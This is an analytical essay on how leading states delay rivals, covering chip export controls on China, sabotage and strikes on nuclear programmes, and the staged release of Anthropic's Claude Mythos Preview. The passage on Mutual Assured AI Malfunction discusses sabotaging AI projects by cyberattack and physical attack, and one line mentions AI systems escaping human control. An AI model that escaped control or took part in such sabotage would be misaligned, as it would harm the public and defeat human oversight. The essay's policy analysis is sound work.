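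Rhodium Group projects how the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad, could change under two scenarios. In one, President Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent their compute through the large American cloud providers. In the other, Washington cracks down on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

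| Scenario | US compute relative to China's in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Robust enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium Group calculates that robust enforcement would double the gap in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. By 2030, the gap would depend as much on Chinese chip production as on American policy. Robust enforcement would more than triple the gap if Chinese production grows slowly, but widen it by only two thirds if production grows fast. Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely settle somewhere between weak and robust enforcement, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation.

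Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the time gained if a doubled gap leaves Chinese firms with half the compute they would otherwise have. In the model, a laboratory needs four times the compute to double its research speed, so halving its compute slows its own research by about 29 percent. The battery follower that was six months behind would then take about 14 months to catch up after the leader halts, instead of 12. If copying also slowed by 29 percent, because distillation takes chips too, catching up would take 17 months. If the leader kept moving, the follower's lag would eventually settle between 6.4 and 9.1 months instead of six.

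These are modest gains for such a large difference in hardware. The estimates might be too low, because the model leaves out any threshold below which a developer cannot train a frontier model at all, and CSIS expects such a threshold by 2030. But other evidence also suggests that an advantage in chips translates only weakly into better models. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated the rich democracies as dominant over China in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but only at parity with it in AI models. That rating is from August 2026, when Chinese firms could still rent American chips freely and were distilling American models on a large scale, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if both became difficult.

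### Signs of delay in late 2026

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, held its quarterly earnings call on 18 November, two days after the new rule became public. Its president, Martin Lau, called the limits an obstacle for every Chinese company because they reduced the advanced compute available to rent or build abroad. He said training would suffer and Tencent's next model might take longer to appear, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026). *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026) reports that Tencent was also leaving some prepaid compute contracts.

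Money was not the constraint. Tencent's third-quarter capital spending had risen more than sixfold from a year earlier, to 81 billion yuan.

Other Chinese developers gave similar warnings. Alibaba said that its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous pace of growth in 2028, and that it would train its next model on Chinese chips. Z.ai's next model was also delayed because of the new restrictions, according to reports cited on the Bloomberg broadcast. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, expected specialised laboratories such as Z.ai and Moonshot to face the most pressure. She thought DeepSeek was better placed because it has concentrated on efficiency and already uses Huawei's chips for some of its work.

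Most of these are forecasts by companies, which have an interest in blaming Washington for delays they might have had anyway. Still, they are specific and damaging to admit to investors. Together they make some slowdown in 2027 likely, though it is unclear whether it will last weeks or many months.

The shortage affects training much more than inference. Lau said Chinese chips were entirely sufficient for running Tencent's models, and a colleague said the chips now produced far more output than Tencent had thought possible a year earlier. Tencent had seen no damage to its cloud business. Alibaba's forecast of slower cloud growth suggests that not every company is coping as well. But if Tencent's experience is typical, the controls will delay new Chinese models but do little to stop people from using existing ones.

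### How far China is from making its own

In December 2025, McGuire made the most detailed public estimate of Huawei's chip production. His middle case matches the high end of published figures, and his deliberately generous case assumes Huawei makes twice as many chips.

| Year | Huawei, middle case | Huawei, generous case | Nvidia | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, generous case |
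|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

The share falls even though Huawei's output grows fivefold, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. McGuire compared the two companies' published plans and found that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as the best Chinese one in 2025, and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. He assumed that Nvidia's output would rise by half each year, and left out all other Chinese and American chipmakers. The numbers for 2026 and 2027 are projections, and a middle case that doubles every year could easily be too high or too low.

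A later comparison supports his view of the chips' quality but doesn't include a new count. In 2026 Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which had been on sale for three months, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

Dates for when China will catch up vary with the milestone and with who is giving them.

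| Milestone | Date | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei makes 5-nanometre chips with its own EUV machine | 2026, with large volumes in 2027 | Reports of Huawei's aims, cited by CSIS |
| Huawei sells a chip that outperforms the H200 | Late 2027, and widely available in 2028 | Huawei's published plan, as McGuire reads it |
| China makes as much compute in a year as three million H200s would have supplied | 2028 or 2029 at the earliest | McGuire |
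| Chinese suppliers catch up with Tencent's needs | "Eventually", with no year | Tencent |

The reported EUV schedule is by far the most optimistic, and it fits badly with Huawei's own plans. According to McGuire, the two chips that Huawei planned to release in 2026 have less processing power than the Ascend 910C, which it was already selling. The simpler explanation is that its factories were struggling to make good 7-nanometre chips in quantity, though a company about to move to much better machines might also accept one weak year. EUV is also exceptionally difficult. A laser has to hit droplets of tin to produce the light, and less than 1 percent of the energy reaches the silicon. Even after a prototype works in a laboratory, it may take years to build a machine that can run day and night in a factory.

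If Huawei keeps to its plan, it will pass the H200 in late 2027. The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100, so Huawei would then be roughly five years behind Nvidia in single-chip power. The gap in total output would be much larger. Chinese factories are therefore unlikely to make up for the loss of American chips before 2028, and might not do so until 2030 if the EUV work goes slowly. The tighter controls may bring these dates forward, since they give Beijing more reason to fund its own chips, as experts told AFP in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026).

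CSIS expects China to hide important advances until they are fully developed, and thinks Washington might discover them only one to two years afterwards.

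## Sabotage and military strikes

Unlike export controls, sabotage and military strikes destroy part of what a follower has already built, so the follower has to redo some of its work. An attacker doesn't need suppliers to cooperate, and it can attack again once the follower has rebuilt. But an attack can start a war, which export controls rarely do.

The effect of one attack can fade quickly, as the example of the two battery companies shows. Suppose saboteurs wreck the follower's newest production lines, so that the best battery it can make drops from 70 points to 40. The follower had been advancing at 5 points a month, so it loses six months of work. But it is now 60 points behind and has more to copy, so it advances at 9 points a month. If the leader keeps its usual pace, the follower makes up half of the loss in about five months and four fifths in a year. It reaches 100 points only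 about two months later than it would have otherwise.

An attack gains more time if it comes late. If saboteurs wait until the follower reaches 100 points and then set it back to 70, the follower needs almost four months to recover. To hold the follower 60 points behind the leader, they would have to destroy another 4 points' worth of work every month. A ban on inputs gains little time at first and more the longer it lasts.

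A follower also keeps most of its knowledge after an attack. Engineers who have built a plant once can usually build the next one faster, unless the attack kills them or drives them away.

### Schram's model of limited attacks

In *Hassling*, the political scientist Peter Schram (2021) models why a state would choose a limited attack over peace or all-out war. He defines hassling as the limited use of force to weaken a state that is growing stronger, and argues that it can prevent a larger war, although academics and policy makers usually see such attacks as a step towards one.

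The model has two players, a rising state and a rival that stands to lose from its rise. They are dividing something worth 1 in total, such as influence over a region. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, sets out one version of the game:

1. The rising state chooses how much to invest in a technology that will make it stronger, such as a nuclear programme. Call the investment t.
2. The rival either goes to war at once or chooses a level of hassling, h. If h is zero, it simply accepts the investment.
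3. If there is no war, the rival offers the rising state a share, x.
4. The rising state accepts the share or goes to war.

The rising state would win a war today with probability p. Investment raises this probability to p + t, and hassling lowers it to p + t − h, though never below p. War reduces the rising state's payoff by wA and the rival's by wD. Hassling reduces the rival's payoff by h²/F, where F measures how good the rival is at hassling, so each further bit of damage reduces its payoff by more than the last.

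| Outcome | Rising state gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rival goes to war at once | p − wA | 1 − p − wD |
| Rising state goes to war later | p + t − h − wA | 1 − (p + t − h) − wD − h²/F |
| Both agree on a share | x | 1 − x − h²/F |

The rival never needs to offer more than the rising state could get by fighting later, which is p + t − h − wA. After making that offer, the rival does best with h = F/2, and hassling then leaves it F/4 better off than accepting the investment would. Comparing this result with immediate war gives the condition under which the rival prefers hassling:

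t ≤ wA + wD + F/4

A rival that could not hassle would go to war whenever t was above wA + wD. **Hassling therefore prevents a war when the investment is too large for the rival to accept but exceeds that limit by no more than F/4.**

Suppose the rising state has a 20 percent chance of winning today, its cost of war is 0.4, the rival's is 0.1, and F is 0.5. An investment of 0.6 would raise its chance to 80 percent. If the rival had no means of attack short of war, it would go to war before that happened, because 0.6 is above 0.5. If it can make limited attacks, it hassles the rising state instead, whose chance then rises only to 55 percent. Both states end up better off than they would in a war.

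The rising state cannot solve the problem with a promise, because nothing would hold it to the promise once it was stronger. Hassling, or low-level conflict, works by making the future shift in power smaller. *Hassling as Money Burning* argues instead that continuing low-level conflict would reduce what the winner of a big war could gain, which makes starting one less attractive.

Schram illustrates his argument with Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor, American operations in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. Hassling may have delayed the wars in Iraq and Ukraine for years, but full-scale invasions followed in 2003 and 2022.

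### How better means of attack can backfire

*When Deterrence Fails* adds uncertainty to the model. The rising state can see its rival's bombers but doesn't know how willing the rival is to use them in a limited attack. The rival may be reluctant because it would lose a lot by hassling, or willing because it would lose little. Schram finds that the rival can end up worse off by visibly improving its means of attack.

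In one of his examples, the rising state has an even chance of winning a war today and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its rival is willing. The costs of war are again 0.4 and 0.1.

| | Before the improvement | After |
|---|---|---|
| Largest investment a reluctant rival meets with hassling | 0.625 | 0.65 |
| Largest investment a willing rival meets with hassling | 0.675 | 0.825 |
| What the rising state invests | 0.625 | 0.825 |
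| Chance of war | 0 | 20 percent |
| Payoff of a reluctant rival | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Payoff of a willing rival | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Before the improvement, going above 0.625 would gain the rising state little and risk war with a reluctant rival. Afterwards, the willing type will put up with much more before it goes to war, so the rising state takes the risk. Schram calls this emboldening. In a second mechanism, which involves no war, improvements can make the two types behave more alike, so the rising state can judge more exactly how much it can get away with.

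The rival in the table is worse off overall, even though its attacks delay the rising state more than before. By the model's formulas, the rising state's net gain in strength when it faces a willing rival drops from 0.275 to 0.175. But the attacks cost nearly twice as much, and there is now a one in five chance of war, so a government that looked only at the delay would wrongly call the improvement a success.

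Schram's main evidence is Saddam Hussein's refusal to readmit weapons inspectors before 2003. In December 1998 the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days. Saddam later told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike, and that he was more worried about inspectors exposing Iraq's weaknesses to Iran. In a recorded conversation, an adviser predicted that the Americans would use air strikes rather than troops because of what had happened to them in Somalia. These sources support the claim that Saddam expected a limited response, but they also suggest that he feared Iran enough to have kept the inspectors out anyway. Schram accepts that nobody can know what Saddam would have done if the United States had been worse at air strikes.

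Schram allows for an exception. If a state could wreck its rivals' programmes every time with almost no expense or risk, the rivals might not bother to start. He doubts that many states can do this, because targets find countermeasures and some will accept almost any hardship to get a bomb.

### Norwegian heavy water

On the night of 27 February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain raided the plant at Vemork, Norway, that supplied Germany's reactor physicists with heavy water. They destroyed the production cells and about half a tonne of heavy water without killing anyone.

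The Germans had the plant working again within a few months. In November American bombers attacked it, killing more than 20 civilians but doing little damage to the heavy-water equipment. The Germans then decided to move the remaining stock to Germany. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, and 18 people died. Together with the first raid, these attacks ended German heavy-water production in Norway.

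Kurt Diebner, who led reactor experiments for the German army, said after the war that losing the Norwegian heavy water was the main reason Germany never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. This is plausible, since the last German experiment, in the spring of 1945, came fairly close with about one and a half tonnes of heavy water, though it was short of uranium as well. The sabotage probably delayed the reactor past the end of the war, but Germany was years from a bomb either way.

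### The Osirak reactor

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq, before it began operating. Saboteurs had already blown up parts of the reactor in France in 1979. The Israeli government said that Iraq intended to use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. Defenders of the raid often say it is why Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

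The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) and reached a more mixed verdict. She finds that Iraq was drifting towards the option of a bomb before the raid but had no real weapons programme, and that the raid triggered one. Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead a secret effort to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can fuel a bomb. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was nearly able to make a weapon.

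Those who think the raid worked reply that enrichment was a harder and slower route than plutonium, and Braut-Hegghammer agrees. But Osirak would have been difficult to use too, because French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. The raid made the work harder, but it also made the Iraqi government much more determined. Whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on whether Saddam would have ordered a serious programme anyway. The raid probably gained time if he would have done so within two or three years, but it brought a bomb closer if he would have let the work continue without clear direction.

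The secret programme was also much harder to find. Foreign intelligence services missed most of it until inspectors entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, so nobody could have targeted it with a second raid in the 1980s.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Journalists and experts generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither country has officially admitted responsibility.

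The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years. Sceptics pointed out that the plant's output of enriched uranium rose during 2010.

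The sceptics have the better evidence on output, but they cannot rule out that output would have risen faster without Stuxnet. It is hard to explain a two-year delay by the loss of one machine in nine, which Iran could replace. For the official estimate to be right, Stuxnet must have had some further effect. For example, engineers may have slowed the whole programme down because they didn't know why their machines were failing. That effect would have ended when Stuxnet became public.

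By late 2013, Iran had doubled its number of centrifuges to about 19,000 and had begun to enrich uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. The 2015 nuclear agreement then limited the programme until the deal broke down after the United States withdrew in 2018.

### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 June 2025 and killed more than ten nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Within two weeks, official estimates of the delay ranged from months to many years.

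| Who gave the estimate | Delay |
|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked preliminary report | A few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Months until Iran could enrich some uranium again |
| Pentagon | One to two years |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Many years |

The estimates differ partly because they refer to different milestones. A country can start a few centrifuges long before it has rebuilt an industry. The governments that ordered the strikes also had reasons to give high figures.

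The limited strikes did not prevent a larger war.

- 28 February 2026: The United States and Israel launch a new air campaign. Trump's aims include making sure that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, as Sullivan (2026) recalls in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*
- June 2026: The two sides have a preliminary peace deal.
- July 2026: American strikes are under way again. US intelligence analysts think they are unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position and see the two countries in an "indefinite limbo between peace and war", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).
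- August 2026: After six months, Iran is still disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and the war is draining American weapons stocks and political support, as Ben Ari (2026) reports in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*.
- 27 October 2026: Grossi tells the UN Security Council that since June 2025 the IAEA has seen no activity to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities. Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) carries the statement.

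Grossi's finding means that the damaged plants have been out of use for at least 16 months. The lowest estimate made in 2025 was shorter, but it may still have been right, because it concerned how soon Iran could recover. Iran may have chosen not to rebuild where American aircraft can bomb again, so the threat of further attacks may have gained as much time as the damage did.

The strikes did less to the uranium that Iran had already enriched. The IAEA puts the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, compared with about 90 percent for weapons. Most of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 percent has already been done. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons. Enriching to 60 percent removes about 988 of the other atoms, and continuing to 90 percent removes only about 4 more.

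Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security that 265 to 287 kilograms of Iran's enriched uranium may be under the rubble at Isfahan and up to 80 kilograms at Fordow. That would leave roughly 75 to 95 kilograms, probably at Natanz. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening, although the site is under constant surveillance. If enriched further, the whole stockpile would be enough for nine or ten bombs. Experts quoted in Ynet's *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026) warned in August that Iran could make a bomb in less than a year.

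If that is right, the strikes have left Iran within a year of a bomb, but the year starts only when Iran decides to build one and manages to dig up the uranium without being detected. The time since June 2025 is therefore a poor measure of the delay. American intelligence had judged before the strikes that Iran was not building a weapon, so Iran might not have had one by now even if they had not happened.

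Outsiders also know less about the programme than before. Inspectors have been unable to visit the sites affected by the 2025 war, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution* that by June Iran had not told the agency what had happened to the bombed sites or the uranium. Grossi can say that nobody has repaired the known plants, but he cannot rule out work elsewhere.

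Most of the concern is about Pickaxe Mountain, a deep tunnel complex near Natanz that Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reported in September that a new study had raised alarm about the site. Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has been hurrying to test weapons that may reach deeper than the bombs it dropped in 2025. The target learns from each attack how deep it has to dig, so the next strike tends to need better weapons to cause the same delay.

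Iran shows some signs of the emboldening that Schram describes. Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to American assessments in September, Tehran believed it now better understood its own military strengths and the limits of American pressure. This belief concerns Iran's willingness to continue the war, but is not evidence that Iran has decided to build a bomb.

### Threatening to sabotage AI

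*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the idea of sabotage to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it first might dominate all others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either prospect would give rivals reason to stop the project.

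"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded, and that states will hold back because they know this. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that the AI superpowers are already in this position. Rivals could start with espionage and escalate to secret sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities.

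Under MAIM, unlike most delaying tactics, a follower can also slow the leader, since the state closest to superintelligence has the most to fear from sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. They want states to use the time to agree on ways of checking each other's projects, and don't intend the stalemate to last for decades.

The threat works only if states can tell when a rival is getting close. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that espionage against most AI companies is easy, and that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. They also suggest an option they call speculative but increasingly plausible, in which AI systems inspect a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules. Spying probably is easy today, but experience with nuclear inspections gives less reason to be confident that AI inspections would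 work. Bombing Iran has not got inspectors back into its damaged plants, and enriched uranium is much easier to recognise than a dangerous training run. A state that misjudges the evidence could attack an ordinary commercial project or miss a secret one.

Sabotage could also escalate into war. To reduce this risk, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear in advance what steps they are ready to take, prefer cyberattacks to bombs, and build large data centres far from cities. They favour some cyberattacks because these leave few signs and because training runs go wrong often enough to provide cover. But a state that thinks its training run failed by accident has no reason to be deterred. To deter it, the attacker has to reveal the sabotage, which gives the state a reason to retaliate.

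Schram's results raise another doubt about publishing the steps. A rival that knows exactly what will provoke a war can go right up to that point and tolerate the sabotage. MAIM avoids this only if sabotage is so easy and reliable that a large project isn't worth starting, an exception Schram thinks few states can achieve. None of the attacks on nuclear programmes from Vemork to Natanz was that reliable at the first attempt.

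A state could try to protect its computers by burying or scattering them. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction or threaten other targets. This argument works well against burying one enormous site. For AI development that needs fewer or less centralised computers, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on AI-assisted inspections and place the problem in the far future. It may arrive sooner, since better algorithms keep getting more out of each chip, and the American rule on rented chips already treats several linked data centres as a single system.

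Destroying a data centre also doesn't destroy the model if its owner has a copy of the weights elsewhere. The delay is then mostly the time it takes to replace the chips. Suppose a developer's stock of chips grows 4.2-fold a year, as the computing power of the largest training runs has done, and deliveries continue after an attack. A developer that lost half its chips would be back at its old level in about three and a half months, and one that lost nine tenths would need about five and a half months.

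A developer that can't buy replacements freely would need much longer to recover. While American chip controls last, an attack on a Chinese data centre would therefore cause a longer delay than an equally destructive attack on an American one. China would have to attack more often, or more destructively, to delay the United States by the same amount of time.

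## Choosing when and to whom to release a technology

A leader can also delay its rivals by limiting their exposure to its technology, because they can learn from anything new it uses, sells or shows off. In the battery example, the follower at 70 points learns from a leader at 100. Suppose the leader keeps its best battery in the laboratory and sells one that scores 85. If the follower can copy only what is on sale, its gain from diffusion falls from 4 points a month to 2, and its total speed falls from 5 points a month to 3.

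A leader can hold back a technology without the help of allies, spies or bombers. But it then gives up part of the benefit of being ahead, because it earns nothing from a product it doesn't sell and can't win battles with a weapon it keeps in the laboratory.

### What rivals gain from a release

Releasing a technology proves that it works, as the bombing of Hiroshima did for the atomic bomb. *Strategic Licensing with Retail Competition* (Kayı and Roig, 2026) models two companies that research the same idea without knowing whether it is feasible. Each company becomes more pessimistic the longer it goes without success, and eventually gives up.

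Suppose a company thinks an idea has a 50 percent chance of being feasible, and three years of work on a feasible idea would succeed 78 percent of the time. After three years of failure, the company should put the chance that the idea is feasible at 0.22/(0.22 + 1), or 18 percent. It might well stop work at that point. If a competitor then launches a product based on the idea, the company should raise its estimate from 18 percent to 100 percent.

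A company that has succeeded can therefore gain by keeping quiet until its rival quits. It earns nothing while it waits, so in the model it hides its success only if it succeeds late, when the rival is close to giving up. Otherwise it sells at once. The tactic also depends on the rival doubting that the technology is feasible, so it would do little against one that already knows the technology works and is short only of chips or engineers.

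A release can also give rivals a design to copy. Blanken (2017), in *America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'*, argues that the United States did the hard research for China by developing its F-22 and F-35 fighters at enormous expense in the 1990s, when nobody could challenge it in the air. The Chinese J-31 is probably based on technology stolen from both. But if spies took the designs, the United States could not have protected them just by keeping the finished aircraft out of service. It would also have had to postpone much of the development work.

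Finally, a release can alarm rivals into trying harder. American performance in the 1991 Gulf War astonished China's leaders, and two years later they reorganised their military strategy around high-technology warfare.

### Blanken and Lepore's model of holding back

Admiral John "Jackie" Fisher, who became head of the Royal Navy in 1904, believed Britain should put off each new warship design as long as possible, let its rivals commit themselves to theirs, and then "plunge" with a ship that was 50 percent better. British shipyards worked so fast that the better ship could still be ready first.

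Blanken and Lepore (2011), in *Slowing Down to Keep the Lead in Military Technology*, turned this idea into a formal model. Each state can introduce a new technology, copy the level its rival has reached, or drop out. A state can field any level up to the best it can build, so a leader can keep some of its ability in reserve. Blanken and Lepore find that a state with a large lead should sometimes withhold new weapons and release them only to outdo a rival's efforts. They also find that a patient leader makes just enough progress to keep its rival imitating.

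A simplified example shows why patience matters. Suppose one navy can already build grade 10 ships and its rival can build only grade 4 ships. The rival needs three years to copy any ship it sees, whatever the grade.

| | Leader fields grade 10 at once | Leader fields one more grade every three years |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the advantage | 6 grades | 1 grade |
| How long it lasts | 3 years | 18 years |

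If the leader expects a war within three years, it should field its best ship now. If an advantage of one grade is enough to deter or beat the rival, the leader does much better by moving slowly. It also keeps higher grades in reserve, so if the rival unexpectedly launches a ship of grade 7, the leader can answer with grade 8.

But the stronger the rival's own research, the faster the leader has to release its technology, and the less it gains by holding back. If the rival could gain a grade every two years by its own research, it would have no reason to spend three years copying a single grade. The leader would have to field two grades at a time to make copying the better choice, and its reserve would last nine years instead of 18.

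### The Royal Navy before and after HMS Dreadnought

Britain had followed a policy like this long before Fisher. In 1858 Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for the navy's ship designs, advised that a country with so large a fleet should not introduce any important change in warships until a foreign power forced it to. France launched *Gloire*, the first ocean-going ironclad, in 1859. Britain launched the larger and faster *Warrior* 13 months later.

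The navy went further with submarines, which threatened its surface fleet and its ability to blockade enemy ports. In a 1901 memorandum quoted by Blanken, Controller of the Navy Arthur Wilson explained that officials had carefully examined each inventor's design and then "quietly dropped" it. He thought this had delayed the submarine by about 20 years, and that a similar policy had delayed submarine mines by half a century.

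Wilson was judging his own navy's policy, and he probably gave it too much credit. France launched an experimental submarine in 1888 and had several in service by 1901. Britain's first submarine, launched that year, was an American design. Britain could not stop foreign inventors by staying silent, and weak batteries and engines held back early submarines anyway. The policy may have gained a few years, but it is very unlikely to have gained 20.

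Britain dropped the policy once competition became intense. In 1898 and 1900 Germany passed laws to build a large fleet, and in 1901 the Admiralty official H. O. Arnold-Forster called for "unostentatious progress" in submarines. By 1914 Britain had more submarines than Germany.

Under Admiral Fisher, Britain laid down the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* in October 1905 and completed it in December 1906, when most battleships took about three years. It had ten heavy guns where others usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any other battleship. Germany did not lay down its first ships of the new type until the summer of 1907, and the first entered service in October 1909. By then Britain had seven, including three battlecruisers, which were faster but had thinner armour. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal for the bigger ships.

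Critics complained that *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete, and Britain had far more of those than anyone else. Germany then had to match only the new ships. Fisher's defenders could reply that the change was coming anyway, since the US Congress had authorised two battleships with only heavy main guns in March 1905 and Japan had begun a similar one that May.

The defenders have the stronger argument. The Americans laid down the first of their ships in December 1906, so waiting for them would have preserved the value of Britain's old fleet for little more than a year. By going first, Britain gained almost three years in which Germany had no comparable ship. A naval race followed anyway, but Britain was still ahead when war broke out in 1914.

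The British case fits the model well, but it is weak evidence for it because Blanken and Lepore started from Fisher's own ideas. Blanken also thinks the policy is harder to apply today. The Victorian navy could largely control what its shipyards produced, but private companies now develop much of the most important technology, including AI. If a government asks one company to hold back, the only effect may be that another company releases the technology first.

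### Supplying a rival so that it does not build its own

A leader can also delay rivals by selling to them freely. A rival that can buy a good product has less reason to develop one, and its own manufacturers lose the customers they need to improve. If relations break down, the leader can cut off supply.

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, made this case for selling AI chips to China. According to Rhodium Group, he and his allies think tighter controls would speed up China's drive for self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. Software strengthens that dependence, because programmers have to rework code written for Nvidia's chips before it runs well on Huawei's. Huang and his allies also see self-improving AI as another step in normal development, so they think it matters less who has the most chips in the next few years.

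The Soviet decision to copy IBM's computers offers some support, since it left the country dependent on Western technology. But China's leaders, unlike the Soviet leaders, have chosen to end their country's reliance on foreign designs.

Opponents of chip sales reply that a determined state buys foreign chips while building its own. Huawei kept expanding its production while Chinese companies were buying Nvidia's weaker chips, and Beijing did not rush to buy the H200 when Washington allowed it. A government willing to pay for its own industry can reserve customers for it, whatever foreign companies offer.

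Companies also argue that if the United States refuses to sell, China will take the customer. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Toner and the host, Rob Wiblin, dismissed this argument for a plan to send hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates, because China could not make the chips for such an offer. Their reply is strong while Chinese factories can't meet demand at home, but it will weaken as those factories grow.

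Making chips and making AI models are separate races. Selling chips to China may slow Chinese chipmakers, but it immediately speeds up Chinese AI developers. In Gan's model, a developer that doubles its compute does its own research about 41 percent faster. A leader that mainly fears a rival's AI models over the next few years therefore loses more than it gains by selling chips.

Renting chips creates dependence better than selling them, because the owner can switch off a rented chip. But customers aren't dependent if they have another supplier, and Rhodium Group points out that Washington would first have to close off smuggling and unregulated rentals.

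### Giving defenders a head start

A leader can release a technology in stages, first to selected users and later to others. If the technology can be used for both attack and defence, the early users can repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tools.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), explains why a head start in AI is temporary. Training the best models keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of reproducing any given ability falls quickly. Within a couple of years, a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a high-end gaming chip. A government trying to keep that ability from terrorists indefinitely would have to watch a growing number of people, and would become less successful at it over time.

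She proposes treating the interval as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Power grid operators could rework their security, for example, and health authorities could stockpile protective equipment. The buffer lasts longer if a leader delays the ability's wide release or if forecasters recognise earlier that it is coming.

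Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. Defences may take too long to rebuild, or somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse by people. She thinks gradual adaptation is much less promising against AI systems that escape human control.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest test of this idea began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic withheld it from the public and offered it to more than 40 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project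 Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

The partners found flaws much faster than they could before. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

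Fixing the flaws was slower. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Its figures for serious flaws show where backlogs formed.

| Stage by 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
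| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects | 530 |
| Known to be fixed | 75 |

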